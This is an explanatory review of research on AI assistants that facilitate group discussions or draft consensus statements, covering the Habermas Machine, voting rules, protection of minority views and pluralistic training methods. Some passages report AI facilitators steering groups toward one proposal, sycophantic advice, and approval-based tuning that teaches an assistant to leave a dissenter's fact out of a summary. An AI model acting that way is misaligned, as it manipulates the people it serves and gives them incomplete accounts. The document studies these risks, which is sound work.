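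What the groups agreed on did change, which a measure of agreement alone would not show. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less of the budget with the problem-spotting facilitator than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summarizing one.

Parisi and colleagues call this finding exploratory because they had not planned the study around it. Nine charities and two facilitators gave eighteen comparisons, so some differences would arise by chance, though chance alone is unlikely to explain these two (p < 0.001). However, members of a group that has just agreed give nearly the same final split, so a test that treated them as three separate people would overstate the evidence. Both facilitators reduced the same charity's share, but both were compared with the same discussions without a facilitator. If those discussions happened to be unusually generous to the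 charity, both differences would appear. A new experiment that named this charity in advance could settle whether the effect is real.

### How repeating a proposal can steer

After reading the transcripts, the researchers suggest that the facilitators steered groups by repeating members' proposals. In one discussion from the first study, three people had to divide money between two animal charities and one that houses orphans. The first had chosen 40/40/20. The second had chosen 50/50/0 but said he could change, and the third favored animals without giving numbers. Gemini restated both splits and asked whether there was any reason to give the orphans something. The first member said she could accept 50/50 for the animals. Gemini then asked whether everyone would be comfortable with 50/50/0, and repeated the question until all three agreed. The group adopted the most extreme proposal in the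 conversation about a minute and a half after someone first mentioned it.

The facilitator twice invited someone to speak up for the orphans and had not argued against them. But it turned a tentative preference into a concrete proposal that members could accept with a few words, and nobody proposed 40/40/20 in the same way. We can't know whether these three would have ended up at 50/50/0 anyway.

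A small calculation shows how much repetition could matter. Suppose three members want to give a charity 40, 40 and 10 percent, so that their average is 30. The assistant repeats the proposal of 10 percent, and everyone moves a fifth of the way toward it. The members now want 34, 34 and 10 percent, and the average has fallen to 26. If they settle on their average, they will agree just as fully as they would have at 30, but the charity will get 4 points less. In general,

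shift in the average = weight × (repeated proposal − original average)

where the weight is how far members move toward the repeated proposal, here 0.2.

The shift is larger when the repeated proposal is further from the average. This fits the study's finding that facilitators tended to shift donations more for charities on which the groups' splits varied most. But the formula alone doesn't explain why the charity's average share fell. If the facilitators repeated high and low proposals equally often, the shifts would cancel out over many groups. They must have repeated low proposals more often, or members must have found those more persuasive, but the paper doesn't establish which.

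An assistant can also introduce numbers into the conversation. In the first study, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini had only a short instruction to help the group reach an exact split. In one discussion, it offered three splits before anyone had stated a preference, and one member replied only "option b". The instructions for the second study's facilitators prohibited this.

### Feeling included

Participants in the second study tended to prefer the rounds with a facilitator. When explaining why, those who preferred the summarizing facilitator mentioned inclusion 90 times, and those who preferred the other one mentioned it 106 times. Yet members did not take turns any more evenly than in rounds without a facilitator. They also posted slightly fewer messages, about 14 per round instead of 15. Parisi and colleagues call this an illusion of inclusion.

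Right after each round, however, participants rated how far they had felt heard at 4.5 out of 5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either kind. They seem to have mentioned inclusion when they later had to explain a preference, without having felt more included at the time. Counting turns is also a rough measure of influence, because a member who speaks once and hears the assistant repeat her point accurately may have more effect than one who speaks four times and gets no response.

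Facilitators sometimes increase participation, as GPT-4o did in Alsobay and colleagues' groups of five. Some members of those groups had facts that nobody else knew, and it is easier to stay silent in a larger group. In the donation study, everyone had read the same descriptions of the charities, so when a member stayed quiet, the group didn't hear her values and reasons but missed few facts.

A group's average rating can also be high even if one member felt excluded. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) therefore measured how much members of the same group differed in their experience. It compared a facilitator that used learned instructions with an expert version. Groups felt equally heard and performed equally well with both, but members of a group gave more similar ratings for safety, inclusion and comfort with the learned instructions. The two versions ran in separate studies with different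 participants, so the instructions may not have caused this difference.

### When an AI recommends the answer

Facilitators that stay out of the decision avoid the most obvious danger, that the whole group adopts the assistant's mistake. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) studied groups that received an AI's recommendation. They cite earlier work by some of the same researchers, which found that groups follow an AI's recommendations more than individuals do, even when the recommendations are wrong.

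In one experiment, 120 groups predicted whether criminal defendants would be charged again within two years. Each member first predicted alone. The group then saw the prediction of a statistical model called RiskComp, discussed the case and decided by majority. The researchers had deliberately excluded Black defendants with relatively few earlier offenses from RiskComp's training data. In the experiment, it was right about only 37.5 percent of such defendants, compared with 62.5 percent of the others.

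Most groups also had a devil's advocate, played by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which argued against either RiskComp's prediction or the majority's first opinion. One version posted three short criticisms and then stopped. The interactive version checked whether each new message analyzed the case and, if so, whether the analysis supported the view the devil's advocate was supposed to oppose. If it did, the devil's advocate wrote an objection.

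Groups were slightly more accurate when the interactive version argued against RiskComp, by 0.135 on a scale standardized for the difficulty of each case (p = 0.047). This is weak evidence, because the researchers made twelve comparisons, testing four kinds of advocate against no advocate on three measures. If those tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong nearly half the time.

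The improvement also came mainly from the kinds of cases in RiskComp's training data. There was no reliable improvement on the defendants for whom that training was poor preparation, where the groups most needed a good objection. The advocate had RiskComp's predictions but no information about how the researchers had trained RiskComp, so it could not identify which predictions most deserved doubt.

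Arguing against the majority had no clear effect. This gives some reason to doubt that the devil's advocate messages caused the improvement in the hiring experiment, since those messages also challenged the group's favorite. But GPT-3.5 was much weaker than GPT-5, and only 17 groups had the interactive version that opposed the majority. Participants complained that the advocate repeated itself and asked about information they didn't have.

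Members of the groups with the largest gain in accuracy gave their own performance the lowest ratings. They also rated their teammates' information as less useful (3.8 out of 5) than members of groups without an advocate did (4.4). In the donation study, people preferred facilitators that had not measurably improved agreement. A company that chose its assistant by user ratings could therefore pick one that makes meetings pleasant over one that improves decisions.

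A newer experiment, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), tested advice from language models themselves, though participants consulted the AI one at a time. It found that the advice brought different people's choices closer together even though the AI was sycophantic. Sycophancy alone would push choices apart, but the advice also contains some common information, which pulls them together.

Suppose two colleagues would budget 20 and 60 hours for a task, and the AI's best estimate is 40. If the AI honestly tells both of them 40 and each moves halfway toward its advice, they end up at 30 and 50. If it instead tells each of them a number halfway between its estimate and theirs, they hear 30 and 50 and end up at 25 and 55. The gap shrinks from 40 hours to 20 with honest advice and to 30 with flattering advice, so in this example sycophancy weakens the convergence without reversing it.

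On tasks with a correct answer, choices converged more when the AI mentioned a number close to that answer, so at least part of the convergence was an improvement. In Hewitt and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, opinions on political questions did not converge after conversations with a model. One possible reason is that information changes people's minds more easily about a budget or an estimate than about a political conviction. Neither experiment tracked what participants went on to discuss in a meeting.

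### Message suggestions and who talks to whom

An assistant that suggests messages to each member may affect a group even if nobody changes their mind. In *From Social Division to Cohesion with AI Message Suggestions*, Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2025) had 557 Americans discuss a controversial political question in 60 sessions. Each session began with several groups of two to four people. After each of four three-minute discussions, participants could stay in their group, join another or start a new one.

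In a third of the sessions, people wrote all their own messages. In another third, GPT-4o suggested messages that firmly expressed the user's position, even if that was divisive. In the rest, the suggestions also took account of the other members' views, and looked for common ground or acknowledged their points. People could send a suggestion with one click, edit it or ignore it.

The researchers measured how much people ended up in groups with others who shared their opinion, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means groups form without regard to opinion. The suggestions that took others into account lowered this score by 0.135 over the four rounds, a significant difference from sessions without suggestions (p = 0.004). The suggestions that only expressed the user's position had no clear effect on the score, but they widened the gap between groups' average opinions.

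Participants revised their stated opinion in only 6.4 percent of cases. The mix of opinions in groups changed because of who stayed and who joined. When people who stayed in a group sent many friendly messages, the group tended to have more varied opinions in the next round. Here, an assistant helped preserve disagreement within groups. Most committees have fixed members, so the result applies more directly to public forums, or to workplaces where people choose which channels to follow.

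One drawback of the suggestions was that people wrote about a quarter fewer messages of their own. Between 37 and 45 percent of messages in the sessions with suggestions came from GPT-4o, and people sent nearly all of these unedited. People who used more suggestions also posted more often, so the heaviest users gave the model's wording a growing share of the conversation.

The experiment didn't give groups a question with a right answer or a decision to make, so we can't tell from it whether the friendlier groups learned more from their differences. A message that acknowledges the other side may persuade an opponent to stay and explain her reasons, but it may also be so accommodating that she doesn't notice the disagreement.

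## Assistants that write a group's common statement

In most of the live experiments, the assistant helped a group discuss and left the conclusion to the members. Other assistants write the conclusion, such as a consensus statement for a citizens' panel. A language model can produce dozens of drafts in the time a person needs for one. Someone then has to choose among them, and the method of choosing can make a large difference to how dissenters are treated.

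### Consensus, compromise, majority view and summary

Suppose five residents discuss whether the council should close Main Street to cars. Three want to close it because of accidents. Two want to keep it open because they fear the shops will lose customers. An assistant could write four kinds of text for them.

| Kind of text | Example |
|---|---|
| Summary | Three of us want to close the street because of accidents, and two want to keep it open for the sake of the shops. |
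| Majority view | The council should close the street. |
| Compromise | The council should close the street on weekends. |
| Consensus statement | The council should make the street safer without driving customers away. |

A summary only has to be accurate, even if the residents still disagree. In a compromise, each side gives something up, and the result may be nobody's first choice. A consensus statement succeeds if everyone endorses it, and they may endorse it because it avoids the question that divides them. All five residents could sign the consensus statement in the table and still not know what to do about cars.

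A draft presented as a group's consensus sometimes states only the majority view. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) trained a model to write consensus statements for small groups. One group of four discussed whether to ban smoking in the home. Three opposed a ban, and the fourth wanted one because smoking puts pressure on health services. The model wrote that smoking should be banned in public places but not at home. The three opponents agreed with this, and the fourth member somewhat disagreed. The statement took the majority's side on smoking at home and left out the point about health services.

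### How the Habermas Machine works

Several of the same researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, went on to build the best-known system of this kind. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, call it the Habermas Machine. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. It works with groups of about five people, in these steps:

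1. Each member has five minutes to write an opinion in private. The average opinion is 65 words long and usually includes reasons.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements.
3. A reward model predicts, from each member's opinion, how that member would rank the candidates.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings using a voting rule called the Schulze method and keeps the winner. It repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners.
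5. The members rank these winners themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of that statement. The system uses the critiques to write and select revised statements, and the members rank those too.
7. The members choose between the best initial statement and the best revised one.

The process takes about 15 minutes per question. Members don't talk to one another, so a fact that one member knows reaches the others only if the model puts it into a statement. The third member of the hiring committee might find it easier to write privately that Candidate A abandoned two projects than to say so in a meeting, but her colleagues would learn of it only if the model included it in a draft.

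### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one, Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups. The mediator, a member of the group, read the others' opinions and wrote a statement, earning a generous bonus whenever the group preferred it to the machine's. Members preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. The mediators had some training but were not professionals, and their statements were shorter (an average of 105 words, against 126). Members still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

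The critiques also improved the statements. Members preferred the revised statement to the initial one between 64 and 68 percent of the time. In a separate test, they ranked revised statements above new ones that the machine had written without their critiques, so they weren't just favoring the most recent statement.

The researchers measured division by asking members before and after the discussions whether they agreed with a position such as "Taxes are too high", and taking the difference between the percentages on each side. A group split three to two scores 20, and a group split four to one scores 60. The average score rose by about 8 points. One person joining the majority in a group of five raises the score by 40, so the average change is equivalent to one person switching sides in every fifth discussion. In one of the three main sets of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from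 22.8 to 38.6 percent, and the other two sets showed similar shifts.

Members of another 75 groups read and rated one another's opinions instead of receiving group statements, and they remained as divided as before. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* describes this as a result about "unmediated discussions", but the participants didn't discuss anything. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the machine brings people closer than an ordinary conversation would. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence when a human mediator's statement had beaten the machine's. The convergence may come from receiving a well-liked common statement, whoever wrote it.

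The researchers then repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. This virtual citizens' assembly met for three weekly one-hour sessions in 2023 and discussed nine questions, without the expert testimony that such assemblies usually hear. Division fell again, and on five questions there was some evidence that opinions in different groups moved the same way. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 percent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country from 39 to 51 percent. Opinions on Brexit did not change.

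Separate groups would move the same way if one side had better arguments or if the machine were steering them. Tessler and colleagues checked whether opinions moved further toward a position when the machine's statements leaned toward it, and found no significant relationship. This makes the simplest kind of steering less likely, but the check would not detect a machine that took a balanced position while phrasing one side's arguments more persuasively. Every group in the assembly used the machine, so there was no comparison with similar people who discussed the same questions without it.

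### What happened to minority views

Two accounts of the study differ on how well the machine's statements represented minority views, but both are accurate because they describe different tests. Tessler and colleagues write in the abstract that successful statements "incorporated dissenting voices while respecting the majority position". The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reports that the machine's statements did not differ significantly from human ones in including the minority's position.

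In the comparison with human statements, 155 outside raters judged the machine's statements to be clearer and better at capturing the majority's view. They found no significant difference in how well the two kinds of statement captured the minority's view. That experiment had no critique round, so the raters saw only initial statements.

The finding about dissenting voices comes from an analysis of the texts, including the revised ones. The researchers converted each opinion and statement into an embedding and located it on a line between "disagree" and "agree". They then calculated what mixture of the majority's and minority's positions best matched the statement's position. Suppose the majority's opinions average 0.8 on this line and the minority's average 0.2. A statement that gives the minority a weight of w is then at

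0.8 − 0.6w

Minorities made up 29 percent of members on average. They had a matching weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. In this example, the critiques would move the statement from about 0.63 to 0.58. The increase in weight is good evidence that a chance to object gives a minority some influence over the text.

But the calculation measures only a text's position on the line, so a vague statement near the middle could get the same score as one that sets out the minority's reasons in full. In an example from Bakker and colleagues, one of three people wanted lower speed limits because driving fast wastes fuel, pollutes and causes deaths. Their model wrote that current limits were appropriate but that people needed to learn more about the effects of fast driving on fuel and pollution. This statement keeps two of the dissenter's reasons but drops her conclusion.

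Members' own opinions also moved more often toward the majority than toward the minority. In the study by Tessler and colleagues, when a group disagreed at the start, the majority grew in 29 to 32 percent of rounds and the minority grew in 20 to 26 percent. Minorities therefore lost supporters on balance, even though the revised statements gave them more than their share of the text. A group that keeps only the statement might not notice that its minority has shrunk.

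### How the voting rule treats a dissenter

Suppose five members rate two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with 4 as neutral.

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Member 5 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 5.0 | 1 |
| Statement B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.8 | 4 |

Statement A has the higher average, and four of the five members prefer it. But a rule that protects the least satisfied member chooses B, which no member loves or opposes.

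There are also rules between these two. Bakker and colleagues used a family of them from welfare economics, which scores a statement by

(average of u^(1 − α))^(1/(1 − α))

where u is each member's rating and α sets how much extra weight low ratings get. (At α = 1, the rule multiplies the ratings instead.) At α = 0 the score is the plain average, and as α grows it approaches the lowest rating. In this example, the choice switches from A to B when α reaches about 0.33, so even mild concern for the dissenter is enough.

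The Habermas Machine uses rankings instead of ratings. Under the Schulze method, a statement that beats every other one in head-to-head votes always wins, so A wins here by four votes to one. If Member 4 shared Member 5's ratings, the averages would be 4.0 for A and 4.6 for B, but A would still win by three votes to two, because a ranking doesn't record how strongly the outvoted members object.

Rankings have an advantage, though. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), an essay by some of the machine's developers, points out that rules that compare the strength of people's preferences reward those who exaggerate. Suppose there is also a Statement C, which Member 5 rates 6 and everyone else rates 3. If Member 5 falsely rates B at 2, the lowest ratings for A, B and C are 1, 2 and 3. C then wins under the rule that protects the least satisfied member, even though four of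 the five members somewhat disagree with it.

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, criticize the Schulze method for overriding minorities and propose a limited veto instead. Members who make up a share t of the group can block a statement if they all prefer more than a share 1 − t of the possible statements to it. With five members and ten equally likely drafts, one member can block only her last choice, because she must prefer the other nine drafts to the one she blocks. Two members with the same ranking can block their last three choices.

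How much this protects a dissenter depends on what the model tends to write. Member 5 can block A if nine of the ten drafts resemble B and one resembles A, but not if half resemble each. Chooi and colleagues accept that voters must find the mix of possible statements broadly acceptable. They tested several rules on preferences that ChatGPT had invented for imaginary voters and found that the Schulze method could choose statements that coalitions of voters should have been able to block.

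It is unclear how much the choice of rule matters in practice. Bakker and colleagues tested three of their rules with human groups and found no reliable differences. The least satisfied members were no happier under the rule meant to protect them, perhaps because choosing by the average had already raised the lowest ratings. The choice is also limited to drafts the model wrote, so if all 16 resemble A, every rule will select something like A.

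Leaving out members' opinions made a clearer difference. For some statements, the same researchers secretly withheld one or two members' opinions from the model. Those members rated their agreement 0.47 points lower on the seven-point scale than members whose opinions were included, although both groups rated the statements' quality about the same.

### Keeping several positions

A group can avoid much of this problem by adopting more than one statement. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for representing a population with a short list of statements. To choose five statements for 100 people, the method looks for a statement and a group of twenty people for which the lowest rating in the group is as high as possible. It adds that statement to the list, sets those twenty people aside and repeats the search among the other eighty. A language model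 writes the candidate statements and predicts how people would rate them.

If the model did both jobs perfectly, no group of twenty or more people could all rate a statement left off the list at 5 or higher while all rating the statements assigned to them below 5. The same would hold for any other rating level.

The researchers tested the method on abortion policy. A hundred US residents described their views at length, and GPT-4o used these to produce five statements. Three supported abortion rights and one opposed them. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported legal access in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating. Eighty-four people said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated theirs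 below "well".

When the researchers simply asked GPT-4o for five representative statements, 78 people gave one of the top two ratings. The careful selection therefore added fairly little beyond what a list of five achieved.

The guarantee depends on how well the model predicts people's ratings. In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) doubts that models can predict them well on contested topics. In the abortion study, predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-level scale. When two ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 87 percent of the time. That is fairly accurate for a very contested topic, but participants had first written detailed answers and rated four other statements. A model that has only a short comment from each person would probably do worse.

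The method also protects only groups of at least n/k members, where n is the number of people and k is the number of statements. On a committee of five, two people who share a view are guaranteed this protection only if the list has at least three statements, and a lone dissenter only if it has five. Longer lists can also become repetitive. A follow-up with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), found that one newer method tended to produce several statements covering similar opinions.

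On Polis, an online platform for public consultation, participants submit short statements and vote on one another's, and the software groups people who vote alike. It doesn't need a model to write anything. *Habermolt* (2026) describes this as showing "the geometry of disagreement" instead of reducing it to one text.

Polis also looks for "bridging" statements, which have high approval in every cluster. Suppose one cluster has 80 people and another has 20. One statement is approved by 90 percent of the large cluster and 10 percent of the small one, and another by 65 percent of each. The first gets more votes overall, 74 to 65, but only the second has majority support in both clusters. Chooi and colleagues note that this approach protects only the clusters that the software identifies, whereas their veto covers any set of voters. Votes also reveal little about reasons. If two people reject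 closing Main Street, one to protect the shops and the other because she can't walk far, the software records the same vote for both.

A council given a map of opinions or a list of five statements still has to vote or bargain over what to do with Main Street, but its members can do so knowing which views they are overruling.

### The debate among political theorists

Some theorists object to consensus as a goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes Volpe's argument that a system built to maximize agreement may conflict with people's freedom to communicate on their own terms. According to Volpe, even Habermas didn't think that deliberation should aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the Habermas Machine's target, training data and voting rule all reflect views about what deliberation is for. The choice between statements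 A and B supports this point, because whether to satisfy four people fully or all five moderately is a political question that the machine's designers answered before any citizen took part.

Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement need not express a single view, since people may endorse it as a fair account of where they still disagree. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* adds that a statement could set the agenda for a vote or negotiation by listing what the group agrees on and what it doesn't. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that developers could instruct the machine to highlight disagreement. But Tessler and colleagues trained their machine to win endorsement and tested it on that, so their results don't show how well it would describe a dispute.

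People might also agree to a statement only because its wording is vague. In the groups of five, outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than those of human mediators, which counts against this. The developers concede in their essay that the results may not hold for much larger groups, where training the machine to write statements people endorse could produce short, bland texts. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in stages.

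This could reduce vagueness but create another problem. If 200 of the 1,000 people hold a minority view and are spread evenly across the 100 tables, each table has two of them. If every table's statement mainly expresses the majority's view, the next stage starts with 100 similar statements, and the minority view has almost disappeared. Each table could instead pass on a short list that includes its main disagreement.

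AI mediation may also affect who takes part. In *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch describe an "AI penalty" and a new "deliberative divide", based on a survey experiment with 1,850 Germans. If people who distrust AI stay away, the statement will leave out their views, even if the system treats everyone else's fairly.

The objection most relevant to useful disagreement is that citizens no longer reason together. The developers acknowledge in their essay that people who never meet may not build the trust and empathy that face-to-face discussion can create, though they may write more frankly. Flechtner argues that high ratings can't show whether members worked through their differences or the machine simply found wording that everyone could accept. In Flechtner's view, good deliberation should lead to meta-consensus, a shared understanding of how people's reasons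 connect to the policies they prefer, which people can have while still disagreeing about what to do.

Political scientists measure it with the Deliberative Reason Index. Participants rate a set of considerations and rank several policies. For each pair of people, researchers calculate how strongly their ratings correlate and how strongly their rankings do. The index is

1 − 2 × the average gap between the two correlations

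Suppose two residents have a correlation of −0.6 on considerations and −0.5 on policies. They disagree on both, but the gap between the two correlations is only 0.1 and the index is 0.8, because their different reasons lead to different policies. If their correlation on policies were 0.4, the gap would be 1 and the index −1. They would agree more on what to do, but the agreement wouldn't follow from their reasons.

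Measuring this before and after people use the Habermas Machine could help settle the question. Flechtner applied the index to groups made up only of language models and compared them with human citizens' assemblies. The models' discussions were about as respectful and well argued as the human ones, but their views were only about a third as varied at the start. With detailed instructions on how to deliberate, the models' index rose by 0.029, compared with 0.099 for people. These results are a reason not to replace citizens with simulated ones, but they provide little evidence about a machine that drafts statements for real people, who still write the opinions, criticize the drafts and choose among them.

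## Training and arranging assistants so that dissent survives

Developers usually train assistants by rewarding responses that people approve of. In a group, most of that approval comes from the majority, so this training can teach an assistant to leave out what the minority said.

### When approval rewards omission

Suppose six colleagues are deciding whether to sign a contract with a new supplier, and five want to sign. The sixth writes in the chat that the supplier delivered late to another customer three times last year. The assistant then summarizes the discussion, and everyone rates the summary from 1 to 7. The five prefer a summary that leaves out the late deliveries, because it is shorter and doesn't reopen a question they thought they had settled.

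| Summary | Each of the five | The sixth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the fact out | 6 | 2 | 5.33 |
| Mentions the fact | 5 | 6 | 5.17 |

Mentioning the late deliveries lowers five people's ratings by one point each and raises the sixth person's by four, so the average falls. Training the assistant to raise the average rating would therefore teach it to omit the late deliveries, even if they should have changed the decision.

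Ordinary preference tuning has a stronger effect, because raters choose between two answers without indicating how much they care. Five of the six would choose the summary without the fact, so a reward model would score it higher by ln 5, or about 1.6. If the untuned model writes both summaries equally often and the penalty β is 0.1, the best-scoring model leaves the fact out with odds of 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million to one. If developers used the average ratings as scores instead, the gap would be only 0.17, and the fact would still appear in about 16 percent of summaries.

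Real raters are usually outside the group and may value a complete summary more than these five do. The example shows how approval can mislead, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

Giving low ratings more weight would help in this case. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) proposes tests that model each member of a chosen "jury" separately and then combine their ratings by an explicit rule. One option is the family of rules Bakker and colleagues used for consensus statements, in which α sets how much extra weight low ratings get. Here, the other summary scores better once α reaches about 0.57. Sorensen and colleagues warn that developers may need a lot of data to predict each person's ratings, and that one person's 6 may not mean the same as another's.

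The rule also works only if the dissenter minds having her concern left out. Suppose the sixth colleague heard about the late deliveries secondhand and is relieved when the summary omits them. She then rates the two summaries 6 and 5, as the others do, and every sensible way of combining the ratings favors omission. The ratings measure only how much the six colleagues like each summary, and none of them yet knows whether the supplier will deliver on time.

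### What to reward instead

Variety is the easiest alternative to measure, but rewarding it alone would not ensure that a summary includes the sixth colleague's concern. A developer could have the assistant write ten summaries and reward it when they differ. The summaries could then vary in tone and order while all leaving out the late deliveries.

Faithful coverage of minority positions comes closer to what she needs. Sorensen and colleagues call a version of this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of political ideas people consider acceptable. A model is Overton pluralistic if its answer presents every reasonable position on a question. A position counts as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if large parts of the population agree with it.

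Those two criteria can give different results in a small group. There is some evidence of the late deliveries, but only one person in six supports the point. A developer who identified reasonable positions by polling could miss the kind of fact that makes hidden profiles difficult. For a group's summary, coverage has to start from what members said, however few said it, and include facts as well as positions, because the colleague who knows about the late deliveries might still favor signing.

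A third possible target is a match to the spread of views in a population, which Sorensen and colleagues call distributional pluralism. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the condition as

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

where the left side is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, and the right side is the share of people in group g who would give it. Researchers can only estimate the right side from samples of people, so the target itself is uncertain.

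This is a sensible goal for a model that simulates a survey, but tuning seems to work against it. Sorensen and colleagues compared the distribution of models' answers to multiple-choice opinion questions with that of Americans' answers, using a distance measure where 0 means identical. For Google's Gemma, the distance was 0.36 before tuning and 0.52 afterward. The distance rose in nearly all their comparisons, though the models are now old.

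Distributional pluralism, which matches the assistant's answers to the views of a population, works better when members consult the assistant privately and then compare what they heard than when they all read one summary. If the assistant mentioned each view in proportion to its support, the objection about late deliveries would appear in one summary out of six. If the six colleagues instead each asked the assistant privately, and each had a one-in-six chance of hearing the objection, there would be a 67 percent chance that at least one of them heard it. The developer must also choose which population to match, and no survey exists for a question about one supplier.

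Sorensen and colleagues also describe steerable pluralism, in which a model faithfully takes on a perspective that someone specifies. This could help a dissenter put her case well, or let the group ask how the warehouse staff would see the contract. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* stresses that a change in the model's answer doesn't prove that the answer represents the perspective. Someone would have to ask the warehouse staff whether it represents theirs.

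### Rewarding groups that turn out to be right

The best target for this purpose is whether the group's decision turns out to be right. The developer would wait to see whether the supplier delivered, then reward the assistant if the group had chosen correctly. If mentioning minority facts helps groups choose correctly, this would teach the assistant to mention them, regardless of what the members thought of the summary.

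The main obstacle is the amount of data needed. Suppose better summaries raise the share of groups that decide correctly from 60 to 65 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, a developer would have to follow about 1,470 groups with each kind of summary. The largest hidden-profile experiment with an AI facilitator had 281 groups in all. Outcomes also take longer to collect than ratings, because a supplier's record takes months to build up and a rating takes a few seconds.

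Developers could shorten the wait by using invented tasks with known answers, such as hidden profiles. They might also reward the assistant for each new fact it brings out, since new facts are easier to count than correct decisions. But Alsobay and colleagues' groups heard more facts with GPT-4o and decided no better, so an assistant could do well on that measure without improving decisions. Disputes over values, such as how to weigh a low price against the suppliers' working conditions, have no later result to reward.

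Training only for accuracy can also narrow the range of methods a model uses. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) studies models that practice on problems whose answers a program can check. Every correct answer earns the same reward, so there is no extra reward for keeping a second method that also works. A method the model uses slightly more often gets more practice, which makes the model use it even more. Once a method becomes rare, the model hardly ever tries it, so training has few chances to reinforce it. The proposed remedy is to store successful solutions and train on them again. Without something similar, an assistant that learned only from correct decisions could teach every group the same way of reaching them.

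Most work on training for pluralism rewards a model for its answers rather than for the decisions people make after reading them. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), for example, trains a single small model to present several perspectives, whereas an earlier system needed a separate model for each community and another to merge their answers. The single model could give a committee a better briefing, but the paper does not show whether the committee would make better decisions.

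### Preferring the rare answer that is good enough

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, change which answers a model learns from. Standard preference optimization has the model write several answers, scores them with a reward model, and trains the model to favor the highest-scoring answer over the lowest. Their method works as follows:

1. The model writes a pool of answers to one request, and a reward model scores them.
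2. The answers that score close to the top form one set, and those that score close to the bottom form another. A setting ρ determines how close is close enough, as a percentage of the range between the highest and lowest scores.
3. From the top set, the method picks the answer least like the others. From the bottom set, it picks the most ordinary.
4. The model trains on this pair, and the process repeats for the next request.

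If c is the answer from the top set and r the one from the bottom set, training reduces

−log σ(β log(π(c)/π₀(c)) − β log(π(r)/π₀(r)))

where π is the probability the model now gives an answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before training, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The expression gets smaller as c becomes more likely relative to r than it was at the start.

In the supplier example, suppose the assistant writes ten summaries. Eight omit the late deliveries and score 5.33, one mentions them and scores 5.17, and one is garbled and scores 3. The scores span 2.33 points, so with ρ at 10 percent, the top set includes every summary that scores above about 5.10. Standard training would pick one of the eight, but the new method picks the one that mentions the late deliveries because it is the rarest in that set.

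Lanchantin and colleagues tested the method on a small model from Meta. When they asked the original model for a random person, it named the person Astrid more than 10 percent of the time. After training, the model invented people whose names, birthplaces and jobs were up to 45.6 percent more varied than after standard preference optimization, without a loss of quality. On a story task, diversity increased by 74.6 percent.

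Names and stories are an easy test for the method, because a rare name is as good as a common one. In a group's summary, the method doesn't distinguish a neglected fact from a strange addition. If the tenth summary had contained an invented complaint about the supplier and scored 5.17, the method would still have picked it. It would be safer to define rarity by which members' points a summary includes, and to exclude any summary with a claim that nobody made. The method can use any measure of diversity, so a developer could try this, but would first need a reliable measure.

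### Asking for several answers

Users can get more varied answers without waiting for better training. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trace part of the narrowing to raters' taste for familiar text and propose asking the model for five answers with their probabilities. If you ask a tuned model for one joke about coffee, it tends to give the most typical joke, but if you ask for a set of jokes with probabilities, the most typical reply is a varied set, which is closer to what the model learned before tuning.

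Asking Claude for US states in this way produced probabilities close to each state's frequency in a large collection of web text, while direct requests kept producing California and Texas. In creative writing, the method's answers were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct requests, and it recovered about two-thirds of the diversity the model had before tuning. The gains in diversity were larger for more capable models.

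Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are, is a poor substitute. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* reports that when models had to choose among equally likely options, the gap between the model's top choice and the others sometimes exceeded 14 on a logarithmic scale. That means odds of more than a million to one at the standard temperature of 1, and about 1,100 to one at a temperature of 2.

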